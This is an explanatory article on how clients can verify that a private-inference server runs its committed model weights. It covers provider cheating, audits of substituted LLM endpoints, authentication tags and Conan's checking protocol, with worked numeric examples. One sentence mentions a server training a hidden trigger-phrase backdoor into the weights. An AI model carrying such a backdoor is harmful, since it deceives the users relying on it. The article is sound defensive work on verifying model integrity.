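# Committing to Model Weights in Private Inference: How a Client Can Know the Server Did Not Swap the Model

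## Private inference, cheating servers and commitments

Private inference is a family of cryptographic methods for running a machine learning model without the server learning the client's input or the client learning the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. In a typical case, a hospital wants a diagnosis from a company's model. The hospital is not allowed to share its patients' scans, and the company does not want to share a model that was expensive to train. The two run a protocol in which they exchange messages that look random to the recipient. At the end, the hospital has its diagnosis and neither side has seen the other's data.

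The model is a function f that takes weights W and an input x, and the client receives y = f(W, x). Protocols usually assume that the architecture f is public. Both parties know the number, type and size of the layers, and the server keeps only the values in W secret. The reason is largely practical, since the parties carry out matching steps for every layer and can hardly avoid learning how many there are. Some providers would like to hide the architecture too. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a proof system for language model services that aims to conceal depth and width, though its current version still fixes the network's coarse dimensions in public.

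Keeping W secret protects the server, but it also means the client cannot tell whether its answer came from the model it is paying for.

### How a server can cheat

The obvious motive for cheating is money. A server can run a smaller model than the one it advertises, or a more heavily quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits (4 instead of 16, say) and so needs less memory and computation. It can switch models between queries and use the advertised one only when few customers are waiting. It can also serve different models to different clients, which matters a lot if one of them is a regulator. A server that wants to do harm can alter the weights, for instance by training in a hidden behaviour that a certain phrase triggers, or it can leave the weights unchanged and deliberately compute incorrectly.

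Song lists some less obvious ways a language model provider can cheat. It can drop the early part of a long conversation, swap the hidden instructions that precede the user's text, reduce the amount of reasoning the model does, or return a stored answer to a similar earlier request. None of these changes the weights W, so a commitment to W does not rule them out.

In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) name and define service integrity, the property that all these cheats violate. For every request in a given workload, the distribution of served answers must lie within a distance ε of the contracted model's, and the bill must match the published price for the tokens used. Of the 120 security studies they surveyed, 44.2% concerned how models behave under attack, while service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together made up 13.3%. They also found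 no cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider that a customer could adopt alone. A customer cannot adopt weight commitments alone either, because the server has to agree to make one.

### Evidence from commercial services

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, audited four of Meta's Llama models as nine companies served them in the summer of 2024, for a total of 31 commercial endpoints (one model at one provider). Meta publishes the Llama weights, so they could run the original models themselves. They drew an average of ten completions per prompt from each source, for sets of 20 to 25 prompts, and compared the texts position by position. If texts from different sources agree less often than texts from the same source, they probably come from different models. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, even though the test accepted a match with the weights at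 either of two standard precisions. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A failure does not prove a swap, because quantisation, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings can also cause one.

Resellers look worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", third-party services that sell indirect access to leading models, often in countries where the official provider does not sell. They identified 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Their fingerprinting tool sends an endpoint a set of questions and looks for the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At two of the services, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small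 open model.

The tool was right 96% of the time on test endpoints that Zhang and colleagues had set up, so these failures are unlikely to be mostly noise. Still, for four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, which is hard to explain as a way to save money. The opposite disagreement occurred with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched its own fingerprint at all three services even though its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 83.82% at the official service to about 37% at the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence of which model ran, but not as proof, and that seems right.

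Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence with a different kind of probe. In *KBF*, they asked resellers for obscure numerical facts on which the official model consistently gives the same answer, right or wrong, and on which other models tend to differ. Seven of 28 endpoints on six platforms differed too much from the reference answers, and six of the seven were sold as Anthropic's Claude models. One Claude Opus 4.6 endpoint disagreed with the reference on 47.9% of the questions, while the official model disagreed with itself on 4.3%. Seven platforms sold Opus at two prices; the cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one. Fang and colleagues do not establish a cause, but failures concentrated at the lower price fit deliberate substitution better than accident.

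Subtler cheats are much harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran controlled tests in which they trained classifiers to tell the text of models quantised to 8 bits from that of the originals. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Benchmark scores hardly helped, because Llama-3 70B scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.84% at 8 bits. Gao and colleagues' test could detect quantisation in the larger Llama models, but it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy. A server can also learn to recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

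Detection has improved since then, at least for crude swaps. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours and records how often it picks each one. With 250 requests per audit, the paper reports high detection rates across all 240 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute, drawn from 16 models. An audit cost less than five US cents for each of the four models priced. The method needs a trusted endpoint for comparison, and because it tests only behaviour, it cannot distinguish a change of weights from a change in the surrounding software.

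Partial substitution remains hard to detect because honest providers also differ in sampling temperature, hidden prompts and other settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that two earlier tests, once recalibrated to tolerate such differences, had no power to detect a provider that swaps 10% of its answers, given 200 requests. The company's own test caught this at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, it never caught the 10% swap and caught a 25% swap only 7% of the time. Detection of quantised models is also inconsistent. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), one probe could expose a 4-bit copy of a small 16-bit model in about 72 queries when the copy answered a tenth of them, while another probe could not distinguish the copy from background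 noise.

A customer with a trusted reference can now detect a complete swap for pennies. But the hospital cares about particular answers, and no statistical audit can verify one of those. Cai and colleagues favour trusted hardware, which attests to the software and weights it runs but requires the client to trust the chip maker. *AViD Workshop 2026*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. Cryptographic protocols are meant to provide a similar link between outputs and weights without trusted hardware.

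### Semi-honest and malicious parties

Cryptographers classify dishonest parties by what they are willing to do. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages it sees. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way.

*Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) points out that most private inference protocols assume a semi-honest server, and objects that nothing holds a real server to that assumption. Protocols with malicious security drop the assumption. They usually offer security "with abort", meaning that if the server deviates from the protocol, the client notices and stops, getting no answer rather than a false one. But the server still chooses what it feeds into the protocol, so it can commit input substitution by entering the wrong weights and then following every step correctly. The earlier maliciously secure protocols that Dong and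 colleagues reviewed guarantee a correct computation but would still accept a low-quality model.

### The cryptographic tools

A secret share is one of two or more random-looking pieces that add up to a value. Suppose the value is 37 and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so only the last two digits of a sum count. If the first share is a random number, say 81, the second is 56, because 81 + 56 = 137, which wraps to 37. Either share alone is uniformly random and reveals nothing about the value. Two parties who each hold one share can also compute on shared values. If they also hold 90 and 35 as shares of 25, each party adds its own two shares. The results, 71 and 91, are shares of 62, the correct sum. Multiplying two shared values requires the parties to exchange messages.

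Sharing a value hides it but does not stop a party from changing it. If the server adds 1 to its share, the pair now represents 38, and the client cannot tell. Many maliciously secure protocols therefore attach to each shared value a message authentication code, a tag that only the holder of a secret key can check.

A commitment is a value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. To commit to the model's weights W, the server picks a random string r, computes c = H(W, r) and publishes c, where H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 256 bits. The commitment is binding because nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same hash, so the server cannot later pass off other weights as the ones it committed to. It is also hiding, because c reveals nothing useful about W. Without r, anyone who suspected that W was a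 certain public model could hash that model and compare the result with c. The hash depends on the weights' exact bits, so an 8-bit copy of a model has a different hash from the original even when no classifier can tell their outputs apart.

The owner of a commitment normally opens it by revealing W and r, and the other party recomputes the hash. In private inference, the server cannot do this because it would reveal the weights to the client. The client needs some assurance that the server used the committed weights in the computation, without the server opening the commitment. Most of the technical difficulty comes from this requirement.

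The protocols repeatedly use four more tools. In oblivious transfer, a receiver obtains one of a sender's two messages. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other.

Garbled circuits let two parties compute any function of their private inputs. One party writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and picks two random strings for every wire, one standing for 0 and one for 1. It then encrypts each gate's truth table so that one string per input wire decrypts exactly one output string. The other party gets the strings for its own input bits by oblivious transfer and evaluates the circuit without knowing which bits the intermediate strings stand for.

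With additively homomorphic encryption, anyone can add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known numbers, without decrypting them. A server with weights 3 and −5 can turn encryptions of 2 and 4 into an encryption of 3·2 − 5·4 = −14 without seeing the 2, the 4 or the −14.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A server could use one to show that it knows weights W and a random value r such that W and r hash to the commitment c, and f(W, x) = y. The server usually needs to know the client's input x to write the proof, so the client has to reveal x even though the weights stay hidden. Proofs for large language models also take a lot of computation.

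### Linear and non-linear layers

A neural network alternates between linear and non-linear layers. Linear layers, such as matrix multiplications and convolutions, multiply inputs by weights and add the results. Non-linear layers apply functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, or max pooling, which keeps the largest number in a group. Additively homomorphic encryption and secret shares handle sums of products well but comparisons poorly, because comparisons depend on the individual bits of a number. Garbled circuits work on bits, so they suit comparisons better. General-purpose protocols that treat every operation alike are slow on all but small networks, so practical protocols are hybrids that use different techniques for different layers. They work on whole numbers, so the server first converts its model to integers, for example by scaling a weight of 0.37 to 37.

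One layer runs roughly as follows. Numbers again wrap around at 100, and those from 50 to 99 stand for negatives. The client sends encryptions of its inputs, 2 and 4. The server computes the encryption of −14 as above, subtracts a random mask of 30 and sends the result back. The client decrypts it and gets −44, which wraps to 56. The client's 56 and the server's 30 are secret shares of −14, since 56 + 30 = 86 and 86 stands for −14. ReLU depends on the sign of the total, which neither party can work out from its own share. The two parties therefore feed their shares into a garbled circuit that adds them, checks the sign and outputs fresh shares of the answer, 0, for the next layer.

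DELPHI, one of the hybrid protocols that Dong and colleagues describe, follows this pattern. CrypTFlow2 replaces the garbled circuit with a faster protocol for deciding which of two private numbers is larger, and can use either oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption for the linear layers. Cheetah speeds up the linear layers by computing matrix multiplications as polynomial multiplications. All three assume a semi-honest server.

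In a network like the one above, the weights enter only at the linear step, where the server can multiply the client's encrypted numbers by any weights it chooses. If the server had used 3 and −4 instead of 3 and −5, the client would have decrypted 60 instead of 56. Because of the random mask, the client could not tell from the result which weights the server had used.

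## Fixing the server's input with authenticated weights

The server in that example used the wrong weights but followed the protocol, so malicious security alone, as cryptographers define it, would not have stopped it.

### What malicious security guarantees

The definition compares the real protocol with an imaginary one. In the imaginary version, both parties hand their inputs to a perfectly trustworthy third party, which does the computation and returns the result. An ideal functionality is a description of what this trusted party does. A protocol has malicious security if a cheating party can achieve nothing in the real protocol that it could not also achieve when dealing with the trusted party. For private inference, the ideal functionality is usually very short:

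1. The server sends weights W.
2. The client sends an input x.
3. The client receives f(W, x).

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Conan*, state almost exactly this for their inference protocol, which protects a semi-honest client against a malicious server.

Nothing in these three steps ties W to the advertised model, and the trusted party has no copy of that model to compare W with. A cheating server can send other weights W′, which is called input substitution, and the hospital then receives a correct computation of f(W′, x). Since the server can do this in the imaginary version, a real protocol that allows it still meets the definition. The same gap exists in the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. A secure protocol compares the two numbers correctly, but it cannot stop either person from entering a false one.

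The gap also appears in the security proofs. To prove that a cheating server gains nothing, cryptographers describe a simulator, a procedure that interacts with the server, works out which weights it effectively used and passes them to the trusted party. The simulator in Chen and colleagues' proof does this at the end of the protocol. Whatever weights the server used count as its input, so no choice of weights is wrong in a proof of this kind.

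Some motives for swapping models are weaker in private inference than in ordinary commercial services. A 4-bit copy saves an ordinary provider money, but a private inference protocol typically encodes every weight as a number of the same length, 44 bits in Conan, and does much the same work whatever the weight's value. The architecture is public, so the server also cannot drop layers unnoticed. The server can still gain from a swap if the better model is expensive to train or license, or if it wants to keep that model away from clients who might copy it by studying its answers. Private inference also does not weaken the motives of a server that wants to do harm.

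### A functionality that stores the weights

To rule out a swap between queries, the trusted party has to receive W once and keep it:

1. **Commit.** The server sends W. The trusted party stores W, tells the client that it has done so and accepts no other weights afterwards.
2. **Query.** The client sends x. The trusted party computes f(W, x) from the stored W and sends the client the result. The client can repeat this step with new inputs.

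The table compares this commit-and-query functionality with the one-shot functionality above.

| What the server tries to do | One-shot | Commit-and-query |
|---|---|---|
| Read the client's input | Prevented | Prevented |
| Compute a layer incorrectly | Prevented | Prevented |
| Change the weights between queries | Possible | Prevented |
| Enter bad weights from the start | Possible | Possible |
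| Give different clients different weights | Possible | Possible |
| Stop answering | Possible | Possible |

Both versions also prevent some of the cheats on Song's list that don't change the weights. The server cannot drop the early part of a conversation, because the whole conversation is the client's input x. It also cannot return a stored answer to an earlier request, because the trusted party computes each answer afresh. Hidden instructions are harder to prevent, because if the server supplies them, they are a second input that it can change unless it commits to them along with W.

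A server in private inference never sees the questions, so it cannot recognise test questions and use the good model only for those, as it could in an ordinary service. But it knows which client is asking and when, so under the one-shot functionality it could use the advertised weights during a trial period and worse ones after the hospital signs a contract. The commit-and-query functionality prevents this, but the server can still commit to one model with a regulator and another with the hospital, because it deals with each client separately. The functionality also does not verify that W was the advertised model.

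Conan defines both versions. Its functionality for the complete inference protocol is one-shot, so the security theorem, read literally, does not guarantee that two queries use the same weights. That guarantee comes from a lower-level functionality on which Chen and colleagues build the protocol. In it, the trusted party stores each input under an identifier, and later commands use the identifier to retrieve the input. The server enters W once, before the first query, and the inference steps refer to the stored copy.

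### Whether general-purpose protocols already do this

Chen and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that general-purpose protocols with malicious security, such as SPDZ and its variants, can keep the inputs private but cannot ensure that inference runs on the claimed model. SPDZ is a family of protocols that let parties who do not trust each other compute any arithmetic function on secret shares, using tags to detect changes.

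General-purpose protocols can store values too. Keller (2025), in *An Introduction to Multi-Party Computation*, describes such a protocol as a magic black box. The parties hold handles to values they cannot see and can agree on computations that create new values. If the server enters W once and both parties keep their shares and tags, every later query can use the same handle. If the server alters its share of a weight, the tag will no longer match.

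This storage can outlast a single run of the program. MP-SPDZ is a software framework that supports more than 40 variants of these protocols. Its *Input/Output* documentation describes commands that write secret shares to a file and read them back in a later run. Where the protocol uses tags, the file contains each share followed by its tag. The server keeps its file on its own disk and can edit it, but edited shares will fail the check. For this to work, the parties have to keep the same authentication key between runs, and the key has to stay secret. If a protocol reveals the key to check its results, the parties have to authenticate W again before the next query.

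So Chen and colleagues' claim holds if the server enters its weights anew for every query, but not if it enters them once. The claim is also right in another sense, which may be the one they intended, because the stored shares fix W without revealing anything about it. The server could have entered random noise. Conan addresses this by having the server prove, before the first query, that the stored weights reach a stated accuracy on a test set. A general-purpose protocol could do this too, since it can compute any function, including the number of test questions that the stored W answers correctly.

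SPDZ and Conan differ mostly in efficiency. In SPDZ, any party may cheat, so no party can know the authentication key, and the parties hold it as secret shares. Conan assumes a semi-honest client, which can hold the key itself. That assumption makes the protocol much more efficient and the tags much easier to explain.

### How a tag fixes a weight

Suppose the server holds a weight x and the client wants to be sure that the server will not change it. All arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p, so values run from 0 to p − 1. The client holds a secret key Δ, which it uses for all the weights, and a secret random number K for this particular weight. The server holds x and a tag M that satisfies

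M = K + Δ·x (mod p).

The server does not know Δ or K, and the client does not know x or M. If the server later reveals x and M, the client can check whether the equation holds. In private inference the server never reveals the weights, but the client can apply the same check to values that the parties compute from them.

Take p = 101, Δ = 37, K = 20 and x = 5. The tag is 20 + 37·5 = 205, which wraps to 3. Suppose the server wants to claim that the weight is 6. The client would calculate 20 + 37·6 = 242, which wraps to 40, so the server would have to change its tag from 3 to 40. To do that, it would have to add 37, which is the client's secret key Δ.

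The same thing happens with any other false claim. Suppose the server claims a weight x′ that differs from x, offers a tag M′ and passes the check. Then M′ = K + Δ·x′. Subtracting the original equation gives M′ − M = Δ·(x′ − x), and therefore

Δ = (M′ − M) / (x′ − x).

The division always works, because x′ − x is not zero and every non-zero number has an inverse modulo a prime. A server that can forge a tag can therefore calculate Δ.

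The server cannot learn Δ from its own numbers. It knows that 3 = K + 5Δ, but each of the 101 possible values of Δ fits this equation with exactly one value of K. If Δ is 0, K is 3; if Δ is 1, K is 99; if Δ is 37, K is 20. Since K is random, all 101 possibilities remain equally likely, however much computing power the server has. It can only guess, and it succeeds with probability 1/p.

Baum, Dittmer and colleagues (2023) give the same argument in *Sok*, a survey of zero-knowledge proofs that use tags of this kind, and add a geometric picture. The server's x and M define a line, M − x·t. The client knows the line's height, K, only at a secret position, t = Δ. To pass off a different weight, the server needs a line with a different slope that has the same height at Δ. The two lines cross only once, so the server has to make them cross at Δ without knowing Δ.

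A chance of 1 in 101 would be far too high in practice. Chen and colleagues use a 44-bit prime, which puts the chance of a successful forgery below one in 8 trillion. A failed attempt lets the server rule out one value of Δ, which is one reason for the client to stop when a check fails. But even if the client allowed a million attempts, the server's chance of success would still be less than one in 8 million.

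Each weight needs its own K. If the client used K = 20 for both a weight of 5 and a weight of 6, the server would hold the tags 3 and 40, and could subtract 3 from 40 to get Δ. Separate values of K also prevent the server from moving weights around. Suppose the model contains a 6 elsewhere, with K = 71 and therefore the tag 91. If the server presented this 6 and its genuine tag in place of the 5, the client would still calculate with K = 20, expect the tag 40 and reject 91. For the same reason, the server cannot reuse weights from an older model that it authenticated earlier with the same client.

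### Creating the tags

Calculating a tag requires the server's secret x and the client's secrets Δ and K, so neither side can do it alone. Vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE) lets them produce tags together for random values. At the end of the protocol, the server holds a list of random numbers R with a tag for each, and the client holds Δ and the matching list of Ks. In the geometric picture, this is a linear evaluation because the client learns the value of each of the server's lines at Δ. It is oblivious because the server does not learn Δ, and "vector" refers to the list of lines that share one Δ.

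Baum and colleagues describe several ways to build VOLE. In the simplest, the client encrypts Δ with additively homomorphic encryption and sends it to the server. The server picks a random number r and a tag M, computes an encryption of M − Δ·r and sends it back. The client decrypts it to get K. A malicious server might return a malformed response, so maliciously secure versions add checks, such as specialised zero-knowledge proofs. Another approach uses oblivious transfer. In both approaches, communication grows at least linearly with the number of values, a serious drawback for a model with billions of weights.

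Newer protocols create a short VOLE and stretch it. The parties first produce a list in which the server's values are zero except at one position, and they repeat this to get a long list with a small number of non-zero entries. Each party then combines this list with the short VOLE on its own, using a public linear function. The result looks random under the learning parity with noise assumption, which is roughly that a large system of random linear equations is hard to solve if a few of the equations contain errors. The Ferret protocol saves part of each output to start the next round. The parties can produce a very long list this way while exchanging far less data than the list contains.

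The 1/p bound applies to the tags on their own and would hold against a server with unlimited computing power, but the full protocol also depends on these assumptions. If the client sends an encryption of Δ, a server that can break the encryption learns Δ and can forge every tag. A client that could solve the noisy equations might learn something about R, and through R about the weights.

VOLE supplies tags for random numbers R, but the server needs tags for its weights W. To convert the tags, the server sends the client the difference W − R. For a single weight x and random number r, the server sends δ = x − r and keeps its tag. The client replaces its K with K − Δ·δ, and the equation then holds for x.

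Suppose VOLE gave the server r = 88 with the tag 3, and gave the client K = 80. These values are consistent because 80 + 37·88 = 3336, which wraps to 3. The server wants to authenticate the weight 5, so it sends 5 − 88 = −83, which wraps to 18. The client calculates 80 − 37·18 = −586, which wraps to 20. The parties now hold the numbers from the earlier example. The server has x = 5 and M = 3, and the client has Δ = 37 and K = 20. The client learns nothing about the weight from the message 18, because r was random and every possible weight would have produced 18 for some value of r.

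The client has no grounds to reject the number it receives at this stage. If the server had sent 19, it would have authenticated the weight 6, and the client would not have noticed. The server can choose any W when it sends W − R, but it is bound by that choice afterwards. The VOLE functionality in Chen and colleagues' paper even lets a cheating server choose its own r and M. This does not help it forge tags, because the client's K still depends on a Δ that the server does not know. It only spoils the randomness that was hiding the server's own weights.

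### Calculating with authenticated weights

The tag equation is linear, so adding the tags and keys of several weights gives a valid tag and key for their sum. Without this property, the parties would lose the tags as soon as they started to compute, and checking individual weights would be of little use.

Suppose the server also holds the weight 7, for which the client holds K = 60. The tag for this weight is 60 + 37·7 = 319, which wraps to 16. The parties want to multiply the two weights, 5 and 7, by the public numbers 2 and 4 and add the results. The server calculates 2·5 + 4·7 = 38 and does the same with its tags: 2·3 + 4·16 = 70. The client does the same with its Ks: 2·20 + 4·60 = 280, which wraps to 78. The equation still holds, because 78 + 37·38 = 1484, which wraps to 70. The server now has a valid tag for the sum, and the parties did not need to exchange any messages to produce it.

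If the server had used 8 in place of 7, the sum would have been 42, and the client would expect the tag 78 + 37·42 = 1632, which wraps to 16. The server's tags still add up to 70. To correct the total, the server would have to add 4·37, which again requires knowing Δ. The client can therefore catch an error in the weights by checking the result, without seeing the weights.

To add a public constant c, the server adds c to its value and leaves the tag unchanged, and the client subtracts Δ·c from its K.

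A linear layer consists of sums like these. But in private inference, the 2 and the 4 belong to the client and must stay hidden from the server, so the protocol needs more than addition to run on authenticated weights. Non-linear layers need further steps.

### Who can check the commitment, and for how long

The authenticated weights act as a commitment. The tags make it binding, and the random mask R makes it hiding. Unlike a hash, it works only between one server and one client.

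The commitment can last for any number of queries. Chen and colleagues have the server authenticate its weights once, then run inference repeatedly on different inputs. Both sides must store their authentication data between queries, and the client must keep Δ secret. If someone steals Δ from the hospital's computers and passes it to the server, the server can change any weight and adjust the tag to match.

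A server must make a new commitment to update its model, so the client will notice the change. The server also needs fresh random numbers for the new weights. If it first sent 5 − 88, which wraps to 18, and later changed the weight to 6 but kept the same r, it would send 6 − 88, which wraps to 19. The client would learn that the weight had gone up by exactly 1. Reusing the random numbers for the whole model would reveal how much every weight had changed.

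Only the client that holds Δ can check the tags, which makes it a designated verifier. If the hospital catches the server cheating, it cannot prove this to a court by showing Δ, K and the server's messages. Anyone who knows Δ and K can calculate a valid tag for any weight, and the hospital could also have made up the invalid one. Baum and colleagues list this as a drawback of VOLE-based proofs in general. A second hospital would need its own Δ and set of tags, and the two hospitals could not tell from their tags whether they had received the same model.

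*Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge and Post-Quantum Signatures From VOLE-in-the-Head*, by Baum, Braun and colleagues, presents a method for turning VOLE-based proofs for a designated verifier into proofs that anyone can check. The method applies to zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party knows all the secret data. But in private inference the server does not know the client's input, so the method does not carry over directly.

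### The size of the commitment

The server has to send one number for every weight, so the commitment is as long as the model. At 44 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights requires

7,000,000,000 × 44 bits = 308 billion bits = 38.5 GB.

The same model is 14 GB in an ordinary 16-bit format, so the commitment is almost three times the size of the model it hides. Compression does not help, because W − R looks random to the client. On the two simulated networks that Chen and colleagues used in their experiments, sending 38.5 GB would take about a minute at 584 MB per second and about 15 minutes at 44 MB per second. Either delay is acceptable for a hospital that sets up the service once and then uses it for months. The image classifiers they tested have only two and seven layers, so transfer size is hardly a problem for those models.

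The bigger difficulty is that the server must repeat this for every client, so with 1,000 clients it would send 38.5 TB. Each client also has to store a K for every weight, which takes another 38.5 GB, although it can delete W − R once it has updated its Ks. A hospital that uses someone else's model partly to avoid running its own would have to store more data than the model contains. The server needs the same amount of space for each client's tags, unless it keeps the short VOLE that produced them and recalculates them when needed.

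The server would send less data if the numbers were smaller. The 44 bits make forgery unlikely and leave room for the sums inside the network, but most models don't need that much precision in their weights. Baum and colleagues describe a variant in which the values are short and only the keys and tags are long. To authenticate a value, the server then sends only as many bits as the value has. If it treated each 8-bit weight as eight separate bits, it would send 7 GB for the whole model. However, the parties would have to convert the authenticated bits into larger numbers before using them in a linear layer, which adds overhead. The client would also need more storage, because it would have to keep a long K for every bit.

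Even 7 GB is far larger than a SHA-256 commitment to the same weights, which is 32 bytes long. The server can also publish one copy of the hash for all its clients. But a hash has no tags that the client can follow through a calculation, so publishing one does not by itself show that the weights the server authenticated are the ones it hashed.

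## Running inference on the committed weights

Once the server has authenticated its weights, the hospital can start sending queries. In Conan, the server computes each layer, possibly incorrectly, and the client then uses the tags to check the results. Chen and colleagues considered following the SPDZ family instead, where the parties prepare authenticated random multiplications in advance and use them up as they compute. They rejected this because the preparation needs computationally heavy tools, such as homomorphic encryption with zero-knowledge proofs. Checking afterwards takes little computation because the client can combine hundreds of thousands of checks into one.

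### Sharing the client's input

We can follow a query through one layer using the weights 5 and 7 from the earlier example. The client's secret key Δ is still 37, and numbers wrap around at 101. The client again wants to compute 5·2 + 7·4 = 38, but this time its inputs, 2 and 4, are private.

The client first splits the inputs into secret shares. It picks 10 and 20 at random as the server's shares and keeps 2 − 10 = −8, which wraps to 93, and 4 − 20 = −16, which wraps to 85. Because the client knows Δ, it can make tags for the server's shares without VOLE. It picks 4 and 6 as random tags and calculates the matching values of K: 4 − 37·10 wraps to 38, and 6 − 37·20 wraps to 74. It then sends the server its shares and their tags.

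Only the server's shares have tags, because a semi-honest client will not tamper with its own shares. In SPDZ, the tags have to cover the whole value.

The table shows what each party holds as the query moves through the layer.

| After this step | Client holds | Server holds |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Δ = 37; K = 20 and 60 | Weights 5 and 7; tags 3 and 16 |
| Sharing the input | Shares 93 and 85; K = 38 and 74 | Shares 10 and 20; tags 4 and 6 |
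| Linear layer | Share 30; K = 66 | Share 8; tag 59 |
| ReLU | Share 49; K = 63 | Share 90; tag 60 |

In every row, the server's tag equals K plus 37 times the server's number. From the second row on, the two parties' shares add up to the true values, which are 2 and 4, then 38, and then 38 again because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. A deeper network repeats the last two steps. After the final layer, the server sends its share of the result and the tag to the client, which checks the tag and adds the two shares to get the answer.

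### The linear layer

Write x_S for the server's share of the input and x_C for the client's. The layer's output is then

W·x = W·x_S + W·x_C.

The server knows both W and x_S, so it computes the first product by itself: 5·10 + 7·20 = 190, which wraps to 89. Chen and colleagues call this number ν. The server authenticates ν the same way it authenticated its weights, by sending the difference between ν and a fresh random number from VOLE. Suppose this leaves the server with the tag 50 and the client with K = 90. The tag commits the server to 89 but does not prove that 89 is the correct product, so the client checks that separately.

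The second product involves the client's share, which the server must not see. The client encrypts 93 and 85 and sends them. The server works on the encrypted values. It computes 5·93 + 7·85 = 1060, which wraps to 50, subtracts a random mask of 20 and sends back the result. The client decrypts it and gets 30. So far, this is the same as in a semi-honest protocol.

Conan adds a second encrypted message that carries the tags through the same calculation. The server picks a random number, 9, as the tag for its new share, 20. Under the encryption, it multiplies its old tags by the client's shares and subtracts the total from 9. That gives 9 − (3·93 + 16·85) = −1630, which wraps to 87. The client decrypts 87 and calculates

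K = 87 + (20·93 + 60·85) + 37·30 = 8157,

which wraps to 77. This is the right value, because 77 + 37·20 = 817, which wraps to 9. It works for any weights, since each weight's tag and K differ by exactly Δ times the weight, and the term 37·30 accounts for the part of the product that the client now holds.

Suppose the server had used 8 instead of 7 in the first message. The client would have decrypted 14 instead of 30, and its K would have been 91. The correct tag for the server's share would then be 91 + 37·20 = 831, which wraps to 23, but the server holds 9. To correct the tag, the server would have to add 37·85, and it knows neither 37 nor 85.

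Finally, each party adds up its values. The server's share is 89 + 20 = 109, which wraps to 8, and its tag is 50 + 9 = 59. The client's share is 30, and its K is 90 + 77 = 167, which wraps to 66.

To get the term 20·93 + 60·85, the client has to multiply the K of every weight by one of its own shares. These are ordinary multiplications, much faster than encrypted ones, but there are as many of them as in the layer itself. A hospital's computer therefore does about as much plain arithmetic as if it ran the model's linear layers itself.

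### Checking a claimed product

The client still has to check that 89 is 5·10 + 7·20, although it knows none of these numbers. Conan does this with a method that Yang, Sarkar and colleagues developed for zero-knowledge proofs in *QuickSilver* (2021).

Take a single weight w, a share s and a claimed product ν. The server has authenticated all three, so it holds the tags M_w, M_s and M_ν, and the client holds K_w, K_s and K_ν. The client computes K_w·K_s + Δ·K_ν. Each K equals the tag minus Δ times the value, and substituting this gives

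K_w·K_s + Δ·K_ν = M_w·M_s − Δ·(w·M_s + s·M_w − M_ν) + Δ²·(w·s − ν).

If the product is correct, the last term is zero. Call the client's number on the left K, and let M = M_w·M_s and d = w·M_s + s·M_w − M_ν, both of which the server can compute. The equation then becomes M = K + Δ·d, which has the same form as the equation for a tag. The parties can therefore check a multiplication as if d were an ordinary authenticated value.

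For a sum of products, each party adds up its terms. In the example, the server gets M = 3·4 + 16·6 = 108, which wraps to 7, and

d = (5·4 + 10·3) + (7·6 + 20·16) − 50 = 362,

which wraps to 59. The client gets 20·38 + 60·74 + 37·90 = 8530, which wraps to 46. The equation holds, because 46 + 37·59 = 2229, which wraps to 7. If the server had claimed 90 instead of 89, the client would have had K = 91 and expected M to be 52.

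A server with a wrong product can try to pass by sending false values of M and d. If the product is off by 1, it needs changes to M and d for which

Δ² − (change in d)·Δ + (change in M) = 0.

A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, and the server can choose which two values of Δ to guess. For example, if it adds 30 to d and 200 to M, it passes if Δ is 10 or 20. Its chance of success is therefore at most 2/p, twice the chance of forging a tag.

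One such equation covers a sum of any length, which reduces communication. Yang and colleagues tested this by proving the product of two secret matrices, each with 1,024 rows and columns. Checking the multiplications one at a time took 316 seconds and 8.6 GB of data, while checking whole sums took 10 seconds and 25.2 MB.

### Replacing a matrix with one row

A real layer has many outputs. If W has m rows and n columns, the server's part of the layer, ν = W·x_S, contains m sums of n products each, or m·n products in total. Conan reduces these m·n products to n.

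After the server has authenticated ν, the client picks a vector a of m random numbers and sends it to the server. Both parties use a to combine the m rows of W into a single row, aᵀW, and the m entries of ν into a single number, aᵀν. They can do this without exchanging further messages, because adding authenticated values and multiplying them by public numbers preserves the tags. They then check only that

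(aᵀW)·x_S = aᵀν.

For a layer with 500 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this leaves 500 products to check instead of 500,000.

If any entry of ν is wrong, the combined equation almost certainly fails. If the errors are e₁ to e_m, the server passes only if a₁e₁ + … + a_m·e_m = 0. When some error eᵢ is non-zero and the client has drawn every random number except aᵢ, exactly one value of aᵢ makes the sum zero. The client draws that value with probability 1/p.

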